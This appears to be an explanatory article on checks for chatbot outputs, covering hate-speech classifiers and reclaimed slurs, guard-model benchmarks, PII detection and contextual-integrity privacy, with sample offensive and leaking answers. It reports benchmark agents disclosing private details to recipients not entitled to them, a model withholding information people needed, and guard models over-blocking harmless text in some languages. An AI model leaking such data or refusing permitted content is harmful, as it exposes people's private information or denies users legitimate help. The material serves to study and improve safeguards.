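| "Stop wasting my time, you [slur]." | 0.97 | The visitor asked about opening hours. |
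| "The witness told the court: 'He called me a [slur] and hit me.'" | 0.88 | The visitor asked for a passage from a trial record. |
| "Here is a shorter opening: 'Thirty years a proud [slur], and still dancing.'" | 0.91 | The visitor is a gay man editing his own speech for a Pride event. |

A threshold of 0.5 blocks all three answers. Raising it to 0.95 would allow the quotation and the speech, but it would also allow insults slightly milder than the first.

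Real classifiers make similar mistakes. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) studied 300 online posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here the slur for gay men). Members of the communities concerned judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech. The writer of one post had mimicked other people's slurs to condemn them. The Perspective classifier gave that post a score 0.62 higher than the share of raters who would have reported it if the writer belonged to the group. It gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40.

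The raters judged each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not. The Perspective classifier in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it. For the n-word, its scores differed from the raters' by 0.14 on average when the raters imagined an outsider and by 0.42 when they imagined a member.

Newer systems have not solved the problem. Chance and Chang tested eight of them, including four general-purpose models, on the same posts to see whether they could tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Agreement with the raters' majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Llama Guard 3 put most flagged posts of both kinds in its hate category, although its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". WildGuard's developers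 built it for conversations with chatbots, not standalone posts, but it is still no use for this task because it flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request.

Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The line helped less than the F1 gain suggests, because it mostly made the model more lenient and would also make it miss more real abuse.

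The library's check should therefore receive the conversation as well as the draft. The visitor's request shows whether the chatbot is quoting a record, editing someone's words or speaking for itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models given a whole conversation could still mistake a statement the chatbot had attributed to someone, or had denied, for one it endorsed. Information about the speaker may not help much. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, added signals about the author to a slur classifier for Italian and Spanish, and it did about as well as a strong baseline model. A visitor can also lie about who they are or why they want a text.

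### When human raters disagree

All these tests treat human judgement as the correct answer, but people from the same community often disagree. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 counts as high. Overall alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Raters agreed most on whether a post was derogatory, but even there alpha never exceeded 0.33. The study had only 21 raters, recruited through AI research networks, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that recruiting raters from the affected group will not by itself produce a single correct label.

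A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If four of seven raters call a post hateful, the test set records it as hateful, and a classifier that labels it not hateful, as the other three raters did, is marked wrong.

Some apparent errors also come from differences between policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard, a guard model from Astroware AI, disagreed with English benchmarks, and attributes 51.5% of them to wrong labels in the benchmarks. One benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the prompts HaloGuard had supposedly missed, but only 3% of its false alarms. HaloGuard's developers judged each case by their own policy, so some of these "wrong" labels may reflect a stricter policy.

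### Languages and dialects

Over-blocking affects some groups of speakers more than others. Chance and Chang cite earlier research showing that hate-speech classifiers associate African American English, and words that name minorities, with toxicity. In their own audit, systems agreed with raters least on the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Such a check may block an answer about racism. Ordinary slang can also cause problems. In the study by Chance and colleagues, one post used a British word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur, and Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would have reported it.

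Training data can lead a model to flag harmless text because of its language. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on harmful prompts in many languages but harmless ones only in English. It then flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers added harmless translations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The smaller released model wrongly flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. A version five times larger still wrongly flags more than half in both groups. The developers attribute this to limited training data for those languages.

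### Scores for prompts and for responses

An output check judges responses, but many published scores are for prompts. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, reported in *YuFeng-XGuard*, with the prompt score first and the response score second in each cell. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and PolyGuard covers many languages.

| Guard model | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard test | XSTest | PolyGuard |
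|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.2 / 66.1 | 73.8 / 66.7 | 88.4 / 92.6 | 68.5 / 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 79.9 / 74.2 | 52.9 / 39.5 | 82.8 / 77.3 | 47.2 / 41.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.5 / 82.7 | 87.4 / 71.5 | 94.8 / 91.7 | 74.7 / 66.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 82.2 / 77.5 | 85.9 / 71.5 | 89.9 / 76.9 | 82.9 / 74.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict (8B) | 86.6 / 86.2 | 88.5 / 76.5 | 90.8 / 82.2 | 86.6 / 78.0 |
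| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 86.4 / 80.4 | 86.6 / 78.3 | 94.4 / 88.8 | 85.8 / 79.2 |

The response score is lower than the prompt score in 22 of the 24 cells. Averages can hide this difference. YuFeng-XGuard averages 82.8 on prompts and 85.7 on responses, but the two averages cover different benchmarks, and the prompt average includes one on which no model scores above 42. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic language, however, five of the six models in the table score higher on responses.

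Part of the gap arises because F1, like precision, tends to be lower when bad answers are rare. *PolicyMem* (2026) reports that a small NVIDIA guard model had an F1 of 0.72 for spotting unsafe responses and 0.95 for recognising safe ones on the WildGuard responses. These figures imply that the model was right about 92% of the time and that only 11% to 19% of the responses were unsafe. On BeaverTails, another benchmark, the same model was right only about 81% of the time, but its F1 for unsafe responses was higher, at 0.81, because safe and unsafe responses were more evenly balanced.

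Responses are also harder to judge than prompts. "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, and a good answer to a dangerous question often repeats its vocabulary. Alibaba's team used the SEval2.0 benchmark to test whether guard models allow constructive answers to risky requests. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 was 93.7 on prompts and 80.8 on responses, compared with 54.6 and 40.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 30.3 and 8.0 for ShieldGemma. Small classifiers have a further disadvantage because they can read only a limited amount of text. The best of the models by Minko and colleagues scored 71.7 on PolyGuard's prompts and 58.9 on its responses.

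More recent results for checking prompts are higher. In July 2026, HaloGuard's smaller model averaged 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival tested. Its developers had based their own data on training examples from several of the same sources as the benchmarks, including WildGuard, which may have raised its score. HaloGuard does not check responses.

Scores also depend on how strictly a guard model is set. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and its strict setting counts controversial texts as unsafe. On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the 8B model scored 63.7 with the strict setting and 81.3 with the loose one. On another benchmark, S-Eval, it scored 86.6 with the strict setting and 72.7 with the loose one. The setting closer to the benchmark's policy scores higher, so the library would need to test both settings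 on answers labelled under the library's rules.

### Blocking, rewriting and severity

A check for offensive content usually blocks or rewrites the whole answer. Most of these classifiers score a text as a whole and don't mark which words are at fault, and deleting a word often leaves the text offensive. "Stop wasting my time, you" is still rude after the insult at the end is deleted, and many hateful sentences contain no forbidden word. Masking the slur in the witness's statement would also give the visitor an inaccurate court record.

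Rewriting works well when the answer contains something useful. The energy supplier's chatbot could remove its remark about idiots and still state the £40 fee. *PolicyMem* treats safe rewriting as a separate task and uses a language model to grade the results. The application should check the rewritten answer too, since rewriting can introduce a false statement or fail to remove the insult. If the whole message is offensive, as in the reply about opening hours, the application has to replace it with an apology or a new answer.

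How readily a check should block depends on the harm at stake. HaloGuard's policy places each kind of content in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Room for legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Chemical and biological weapons, child sexual abuse | Narrow |
| High | Violence, hacking, weapons | Meaningful |
| Moderate | Drugs, fraud | Broad |
| Sensitive | Self-harm, hate speech | Depends on context, with a high risk of false alarms |

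The developers build the training data according to the tiers. They set a separate threshold for each label, lower where a miss would be serious and higher where many legitimate texts look similar. The same principle applies to any classifier that produces scores. HaloGuard covers requests for harmful help and gives an insult alone a score near zero, so the library could not use it to catch abuse in its chatbot's drafts.

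One threshold does not suit every category, because the harm done by each kind of mistake varies. Let p be the probability that a text is bad, M the harm of missing a bad text and B the harm of blocking a good one. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is greater than B / (B + M). If missing a bad text is 99 times as harmful as blocking a good one, the threshold should be 0.01. If the two are equally harmful, it should be 0.5, and if blocking a good text is three times as harmful, 0.75. This calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 really are bad. Perspective's scores for texts containing the n-word are not accurate in this sense when the author belongs to the group the slur targets.

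Developers can send uncertain cases to a slower check. The library might immediately block a draft that scores above 0.95 for hate, and send drafts scoring between 0.5 and 0.95, along with the visitor's request, to a model that reads the policy. OpenAI's user guide recommends manual review for ambiguous cases. Visitors in a live chat are unlikely to wait for a librarian's review, so it mostly helps to improve the policy afterwards.

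## Checking for leaks of private data

A check for leaks of private data has to find the personal information in an answer and determine whether the reader is entitled to see it. PII taggers find the information, but the answer rarely shows who is reading it or why.

### How private data reaches an answer

Suppose a medical clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' questions and help staff write letters. Private data can enter the assistant's answers in five ways.

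| Route | Example | What a check could consult |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The assistant recites a stranger's home address from an old web page. | Usually nothing, because the clinic has no copy of the training data |
| Retrieved documents | The search component fetches another patient's file. | The file and the list of people who may read it |
| Earlier messages | A patient mentions a divorce, and it turns up in a letter to the patient's employer. | The conversation and the name of the letter's recipient |
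| Stored memory | A remark from March reappears in an answer in October. | The stored note and the reason the patient gave for the remark |
| Connected tools | The assistant reads a calendar to book a referral and copies other appointments into the email. | The calendar entries and the email's recipient |

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Data leaked this way may not appear in any document, message or tool that the clinic controls, so deleting files will not prevent the leak. The check can use only the answer itself, so it cannot distinguish a stranger's real phone number from an invented one.

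Retrieval can expose private data even when everyone acts in good faith. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that fetch whatever is relevant to a question, whether or not the person asking is allowed to see it.

An assistant with stored memory keeps facts about a user between conversations. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier test, CIMemories, in which models with such a memory often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, no list of PII would include. They also built a gate that lets users select topics and keeps conversations about those topics out of memory.

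Some applications also show or store the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) treats this text as another place where PII can leak, so the reasoning needs the same check as the answer.

### A PII check on one sentence

Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts this sentence: "Priya Nair, of 14 Mill Lane, paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and her phone number is 020 7946 0123." A typical check, such as one built with Microsoft's free toolkit Presidio, would process it in five steps.

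1. Search for patterns. A regular expression, which is a formula for a shape of text, finds runs of digits that look like card or phone numbers.
2. Test the candidates. Card numbers contain a check digit that exposes most typing errors, and software can verify it with simple arithmetic.
3. Tag names and addresses. These have no fixed shape, so a trained model labels them from the surrounding words.
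4. Merge the results. Two detectors may have marked the same or overlapping text.
5. Mask what remains, for example by replacing each item with the name of its category.

The card test in step 2 is the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is divisible by 10. Here the 4 becomes 8, seven of the 1s become 2s and the other eight stay the same, so the total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, and the number passes. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers would also pass, so the test reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a component that also uses nearby words to improve detection, so the word "phone" can support the match on the last number.

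Applying a checksum too early can also cause a checker to miss private data. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) flag anything the text presents as a card number, even if it fails the checksum, and leave validation to a later stage. They do this because validation rules differ between countries and change over time, and because a partly masked number would fail. A number that the assistant copied with one wrong digit would also fail, although it would still expose the other fifteen digits.

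For step 3, the clinic could use OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that runs on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists its eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model has 33 tags. One is for ordinary text, and each category has four, which mark the beginning, middle and end of an item, and items that are a single token.

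If each word is one token, the correct tags for "14 Mill Lane" are address-beginning, address-inside and address-end. Choosing the most likely tag for each token separately might produce an address that begins but never ends. The filter therefore scores whole sequences of tags and picks the highest-scoring one that follows the tagging rules. Operators can adjust the scoring to favor tags that begin an item, which raises recall and lowers precision.

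The detectors might return the following candidates, with invented scores.

| Text | Found by | Label | Score | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Tagger | First name | 0.92 | Dropped, because it lies inside a longer item |
| Priya Nair | Tagger | Person | 0.88 | Kept |
| 14 Mill Lane | Tagger | Address | 0.81 | Kept |
| 4111 1111 1111 | Loose phone pattern | Phone number | 0.40 | Dropped, because it lies inside a longer item |
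| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Card pattern and checksum | Card number | 1.00 | Kept |
| 020 7946 0123 | Phone pattern and the word "phone" | Phone number | 0.75 | Kept |

The merging follows the rules in Microsoft's *Presidio anonymizer*. If one item lies inside another, Presidio keeps the longer one, even if its score is lower. If two labels cover exactly the same text, it keeps the one with the higher score. If two items partly overlap, it masks both. The patient would then read: "[Person], of [address], paid with card [card number], and her phone number is [phone number]." Presidio can also delete an item, mask only some of its characters, or encrypt it so that someone with the key can recover it.

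*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a tagger with 42 categories that can mark one item inside another. An application can then mask only the shorter item when that is the right choice, such as a password inside a web address, and leave the rest readable.

### Why finding PII is not the same as finding a leak

The check masks the sentence about Priya Nair no matter who is reading it. If she had asked the clinic which contact details it held for her, the masked answer would be useless. A check for names and numbers would also miss some private data. It would pass "The receptionist who started in May has hepatitis B", although every colleague would know who that was.

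*PII-Bench* (2026) reports that current models detect personally identifiable information (PII) adequately but are much worse at judging which pieces of it they need to answer a user's question.

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a better definition of a leak. It treats privacy as the proper flow of information and describes each flow with five elements: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the transmission principle (the norm or condition under which the data is shared). A flow is proper only if all five fit the norms of the setting. *Capable but Careless* (2026) concludes that a violation occurs when a flow breaks such a norm, not whenever someone transmits sensitive text.

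Suppose the assistant writes, "Priya Nair's hepatitis B test was positive."

| Element | Sent to the patient | Sent to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya Nair | Priya Nair |
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic |
| Recipient | Priya Nair | Her employer |
| Type of data | Test result | Test result |
| Norm | Patients may learn their own results. | The clinic keeps results confidential unless the patient agrees. |
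| Verdict | Proper | Leak |

A PII check would give the same result for both messages because their wording is identical. If Priya Nair gave the clinic permission to tell her employer, the second message would become acceptable without any change to its text.

Contextual integrity does not supply the norms. Thornton and colleagues give the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which may limit who can see a clinical record but does not specify which nurses in a clinic should see which patients' records. Someone with authority has to decide that. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticizes developers for often reducing contextual integrity to blocking a fixed set of sensitive data, which discards the context the theory was meant to capture.

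An output check can still use part of the idea. The clinic could give the check the identity of the signed-in patient, and the check could then allow details that match that patient's own record and flag all other personal data. This would handle a patient's question about their own address, but not the description of the receptionist or a letter that the patient asks the assistant to send to someone else.

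### Controlling access before retrieval

A clinic can also withhold a record from the model entirely, so that the model cannot reveal it even in paraphrase. An output filter may miss a paraphrase, because it has to recognise private information in any wording.

Thornton and colleagues put a gate between the assistant and the document store. For each document that might answer a request, the gate looks up the user's role, the setting in which they hold that role, and the patients assigned to them. It compares these with the document's label, which gives its subject, its sensitivity and the roles that may read it. The system fetches the permitted documents and passes them to the model only after this check. The gate does not use the wording of the request, so rephrasing it cannot widen access, and it blocks anything the policy does not expressly allow.

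A test of the gate on an artificial clinic with 105 documents and 24 people covered all 2,520 possible requests. The gate's decisions matched the written policy every time, permitting 259 requests and refusing 2,261. This shows that the software worked as designed, but not whether the policy was a good one. In 367 of the refusals, the person had a suitable role but no connection with the patient. A system that checked only roles would have released those records.

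Labelling every document by hand is slow, so the team tested whether language models could do it. Six models, one of them in two settings, labelled all 105 documents. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate wrongly released 9 to 64 records and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 it should have released.

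The models were also inconsistent. When each one labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed from one run to another. A single annotator wrote the policy, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that cannot explain why a model's decisions changed between runs. A document's contents can show that it holds a diagnosis, but not which staff the clinic has authorised to read it.

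The gate controls only which documents the model receives, so it can't stop the model from repeating memorised text or details from earlier in the conversation. It also allows or blocks whole documents, so a billing clerk who needs one code from a record must either see the diagnosis beside it or do without the code. And it can't prevent a leak when a user who is allowed to read a record asks the assistant to write to someone who isn't.

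### Tests of models on contextual privacy

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested that last situation in *AgentCIScope* in October 2026. In one case, a human resources employee asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent reads the candidate's background check, which the employee is allowed to see, and includes details in the update that the manager should not have.

The benchmark has 936 such tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. A language model wrote the tasks and the lists of protected details, and further model calls checked each list against privacy laws and against three different attitudes to privacy. The instructions never ask for protected information, but many create some pressure to include it, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected detail reaches an outsider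 who should not receive it.

The 12 agents, each a model combined with the software that ran it, leaked private data on 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. The leak rate depended on both the model and the software. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one program and 43.6% in another, and GPT-6 Astra leaked on 36.9% and 45.0%. One run without a leak was weak evidence of safety, because repeating every task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so skill at the tasks did not prevent leaks.

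These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and did not show the agents the privacy rules. Comparisons between types of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Pattern-based checks work best on card and social security numbers, which agents already protect fairly well, and are little help with a preference that someone mentioned in a private message.

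A model that leaks less private data can also withhold information that people need. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 workplace scenarios, each with four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. The models disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate but passed on only 53% of the needed facts. GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked in 27.8% of scenarios. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

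The same weakness appears in conversation. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes simulations in which one model held private information and another asked for it. The models holding the information shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with recipients who were not entitled to it.

### How well detectors find PII

Studies of PII detectors measure only the first job, finding the personal data in a text. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 13,427 machine-written records in 25 languages, with 51 types of PII. They ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records, 40 per language.

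The benchmark also grades each item by sensitivity. The high grade covers health, religion, criminal offences and other data that European law treats as special, as well as dates of birth. The middle grade covers names, phone numbers and account numbers.

| Detector | How it works | F1, all data | Recall, high-sensitivity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a general name tagger | 0.20 | 0.07 |
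| GLiNER | Small tagger that receives the category names as input | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained tagger with eight categories | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with instructions | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model with instructions | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Presidio did worst on the most sensitive data because a pattern can match a card number but not a diagnosis or a religious belief. It also found only 2% of shortened items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%.

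The Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 is less reassuring than it looks, because much of it came from the filter's broad label for account numbers, and the filter still had difficulty with categories such as religion. Items in the table also count as found if the detector marked any part of them with the right type. When Vats and colleagues required exact boundaries, the filter's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Exact boundaries matter because a mask that starts one word late may leave a first name visible.

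REDACT's results should be read with caution because its records are synthetic and the two people who checked a sample may not have graded sensitivity consistently. They gave the same grade in 90.5% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The gap between 0.07 and 0.74 is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between the two language models may not mean much.

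In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter, without further training, on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The table shows four of the English benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Filter's precision | Filter's recall | Filter's F1 | Presidio's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
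| Gretel (finance) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The filter beat Presidio on all four, but its results varied widely. On the medical texts, which are closest to the clinic's, about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. This may be partly due to the labels. Hsu and Berlin point out that SPY counts an identifier as PII only if it belongs to the person who wrote the text, so flagging a relative's phone number lowers a detector's precision.

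The filter's average F1 across the benchmarks was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. The low score for names is a serious weakness for the clinic, because a name beside a diagnosis is enough to cause harm.

Uppala also reports an F1 of 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Persian. Those texts come from a collection of encyclopedic and news writing, on which the filter scored only 0.40 in English. The filter's developers intend it to mark private people but not public ones, which would lower its score on such texts in any language. Still, the drop from 0.40 to 0.03 is a strong reason to test the filter before using it with another alphabet.

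An organisation with its own labelled examples may do better by training a small model. In Uppala's tests, a general multilingual model outperformed the filter after training on about 500 examples of general English text, or about 1,000 medical ones. But the scoring favoured the trained model, because Uppala gave it credit for any overlap with the correct item and required exact boundaries from the filter.

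GLiNER2-PII, the tagger with 42 categories, had the highest F1 of five detectors tested on 200 documents from SPY, at about 0.47 for both legal and medical texts. Its recall was roughly 0.7 and its precision 0.35. The Privacy Filter's F1 on medical texts was 0.39 in this study and 0.46 in Uppala's, which used a different sample.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

Card numbers are rare in most applications' answers, so a useful check needs a very low false positive rate. In October 2026, Hsu and Berlin of Cisco compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set its threshold for each category so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them. They then measured recall on two benchmarks. The table shows the results for one of these, AI4Privacy, with dashes for categories they could not compare.

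| Category | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA's GLiNER | GLiNER2-PII | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Phone number | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Card number | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.42 | – |
| Passport number | 0.97 / 0.74 | – | 0.83 / 0.20 | – |
| Social security number | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.13 | – | – |

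The first figure in each cell is based on labels that Hsu and Berlin made with GPT-5 Mini and written definitions, and the second is based on the benchmark's original labels. The detectors' outputs are the same in both cases, but recall for social security numbers falls from 0.92 with the new labels to 0.24 with the original ones. The original labels count "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though it doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin's definitions require some supporting context.

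Their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels, which also guided its training, and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. It is much smaller than the other detectors and processed two to ten times as many texts per second. GLiNER Guard, which combines PII tagging with moderation, still relies on rules to detect phone and tax numbers.

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 100,000 answers a month and 100 of them contain a card number. A check with a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.1% will catch 98 of those answers and wrongly flag about 100 others, so about half its flags will be right. If the clinic let the false positive rate rise to 1%, the check would wrongly flag about 1,000 answers and catch at most two more that contain card numbers. Checking for each additional category of private data adds more false alarms.

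The check will also correctly detect some information that the clinic wants to show. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags organisations' phone numbers, which the Privacy Filter is designed to ignore. The clinic would need to add its reception number to a list of exceptions, or the check would mask it every time a patient asked how to call.

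## Why a check for one risk misses the others

The clinic's check for personal data could work perfectly and still let the assistant tell a patient to fast for 2 hours before a blood test that requires 12. The reply contains no name, phone number or address, and it is polite, so a check for offensive content would not flag it either. Improving either check would not catch the error, because neither receives the leaflet that gives the correct fasting time.

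### The information each check needs

Call the answer y. An ideal check for each risk needs y and something more.

| Risk | Ideal check | What the clinic must supply besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | h(y, policy) | Its rules on acceptable language |
| Hallucination | g(y, evidence) | The leaflet on blood tests |
| Data leakage | p(y, subject, recipient, norm) | Whom the data is about, who will read it, and the rule on sharing it |

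Entailment scoring is one way to compute g, and the extra inputs to p come from contextual integrity.

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a common design in which a classifier scores only the output, so it gives the same text the same score regardless of context.

Suppose the assistant tells 100 patients, "Fast for 12 hours before your test." This is right for 70 of them and wrong for the other 30, who are having a different test. A check that uses only the sentence must flag all 100 replies or none, whatever its threshold, so it either raises 70 false alarms or misses 30 errors. Flagging half the replies at random wouldn't help, since it would catch about half the errors but also flag about half the correct answers.

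The same reasoning puts a lower limit on the error rate of any check that sees only y:

minimum error rate = Σ P(y) × min[P(bad | y), 1 − P(bad | y)]

The sum runs over every answer the assistant might give. P(y) is how often it gives answer y, and P(bad | y) is the share of those cases in which y is bad. For the fasting sentence, the smaller of 30% and 70% is 30%, so the check will be wrong at least 30% of the time when the assistant writes that sentence.

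The limit is zero if each possible answer is either always bad or never bad. "Antibiotics cure colds" is false regardless of who asks or which documents the system retrieved, so a check could in principle learn to flag it from the wording alone. The argument matters most for answers that are right in some cases and wrong in others, such as appointment times, fees and test results.

### Eight answers from one chatbot

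Suppose a patient, Daniel Price, asks the clinic's assistant how long to fast before a blood test. The leaflet gives the answer as 12 hours. By mistake, the search component also fetches the record of another patient, Priya Nair, which contains the words "Hepatitis B positive". The table lists eight possible answers, one for each combination of true or false, civil or offensive, and leaking private data or not. It also shows the results of three ideal checks. Each check has all the information it needs but detects only its own risk.

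| Answer to Daniel Price | Groundedness check | Offensiveness check | Leakage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast for 12 hours." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Fast for 2 hours." | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "Fast for 12 hours, you greedy pig." | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| "Fast for 12 hours. Priya Nair's record says 'Hepatitis B positive'." | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "Fast for 2 hours, you greedy pig." | Flag | Flag | Pass |
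| "Fast for 2 hours. Priya Nair's record says 'Hepatitis B positive'." | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| "Fast for 12 hours, you greedy pig. Priya Nair's record says 'Hepatitis B positive'." | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| "Fast for 2 hours, you greedy pig. Priya Nair's record says 'Hepatitis B positive'." | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Seven of the eight answers are bad. Each check flags four of them and misses three, even though it makes no mistakes about its own risk. Any two checks together still miss one, so catching all seven takes all three checks. In a real service, some of these combinations would be much rarer than others, so these proportions don't predict what share of bad answers each check would miss.

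"Fast for 2 hours" differs from the correct answer by a single digit. The sentence contains nothing offensive and mentions nobody, so checks for offensive content and private data would pass it. If Price follows the advice, the clinic may have to repeat the test, or a doctor may act on a misleading result. The same sentence would be correct at a clinic whose leaflet said 2 hours, so the error can't be detected from the sentence alone.

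The accurate quotation from Nair's record is a leak only because of who receives it, as with the message to Nair's employer. A groundedness check would find the quoted words in the retrieved record and give the answer a near-perfect score. An exact quotation may even score higher than a vague hint about Nair's health, although it does more harm. The offensiveness check would also pass it, because a diagnosis in neutral language insults nobody. A relevance check might flag the answer because Price didn't ask about Nair, but it would pass the same quotation if he had.

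An answer can have two faults, and fixing one can leave the other. If the leakage check removes the sentence about Nair from the sixth answer and sends the rest, Price still receives the wrong fasting time.

### How far a model's own knowledge can replace evidence

A language model used as a check can draw on knowledge from its training. If it has learned that fasting blood tests usually require much longer than 2 hours, it may flag the reply without seeing the leaflet. That knowledge would be less useful if the assistant had written 10 hours instead of 12.

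Real incidents give some idea of how much this knowledge helps. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved and wrote a corrected version of each. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved misinformation. They then ran both sets of conversations through ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose models. The table shows some of the results.

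| System | Bad conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with an attack detector | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

For systems that judge one message at a time, a flag on the user's message also counted as a catch, so these figures may overstate how well such systems would check outputs. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the misses partly to a lack of reliable information to check claims against, and partly to poor handling of whole conversations and of companies' own rules.

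The three general-purpose models did much better without any documents, so a check can detect many failures using only what its model learned in training. But these models were also given the whole conversation and a list of ten kinds of failure, including misinformation, so their training was not their only advantage. Some of the falsehoods were easy to recognise, such as the claim by Microsoft's chatbot Tay that the Holocaust "was made up". The incidents were all public, so the models may also have been trained on accounts of them. Facts that are not public, such as a private clinic's fasting times, would be a harder test. GPT-4o may have had a further advantage because it drafted the corrected conversations, which people then edited.

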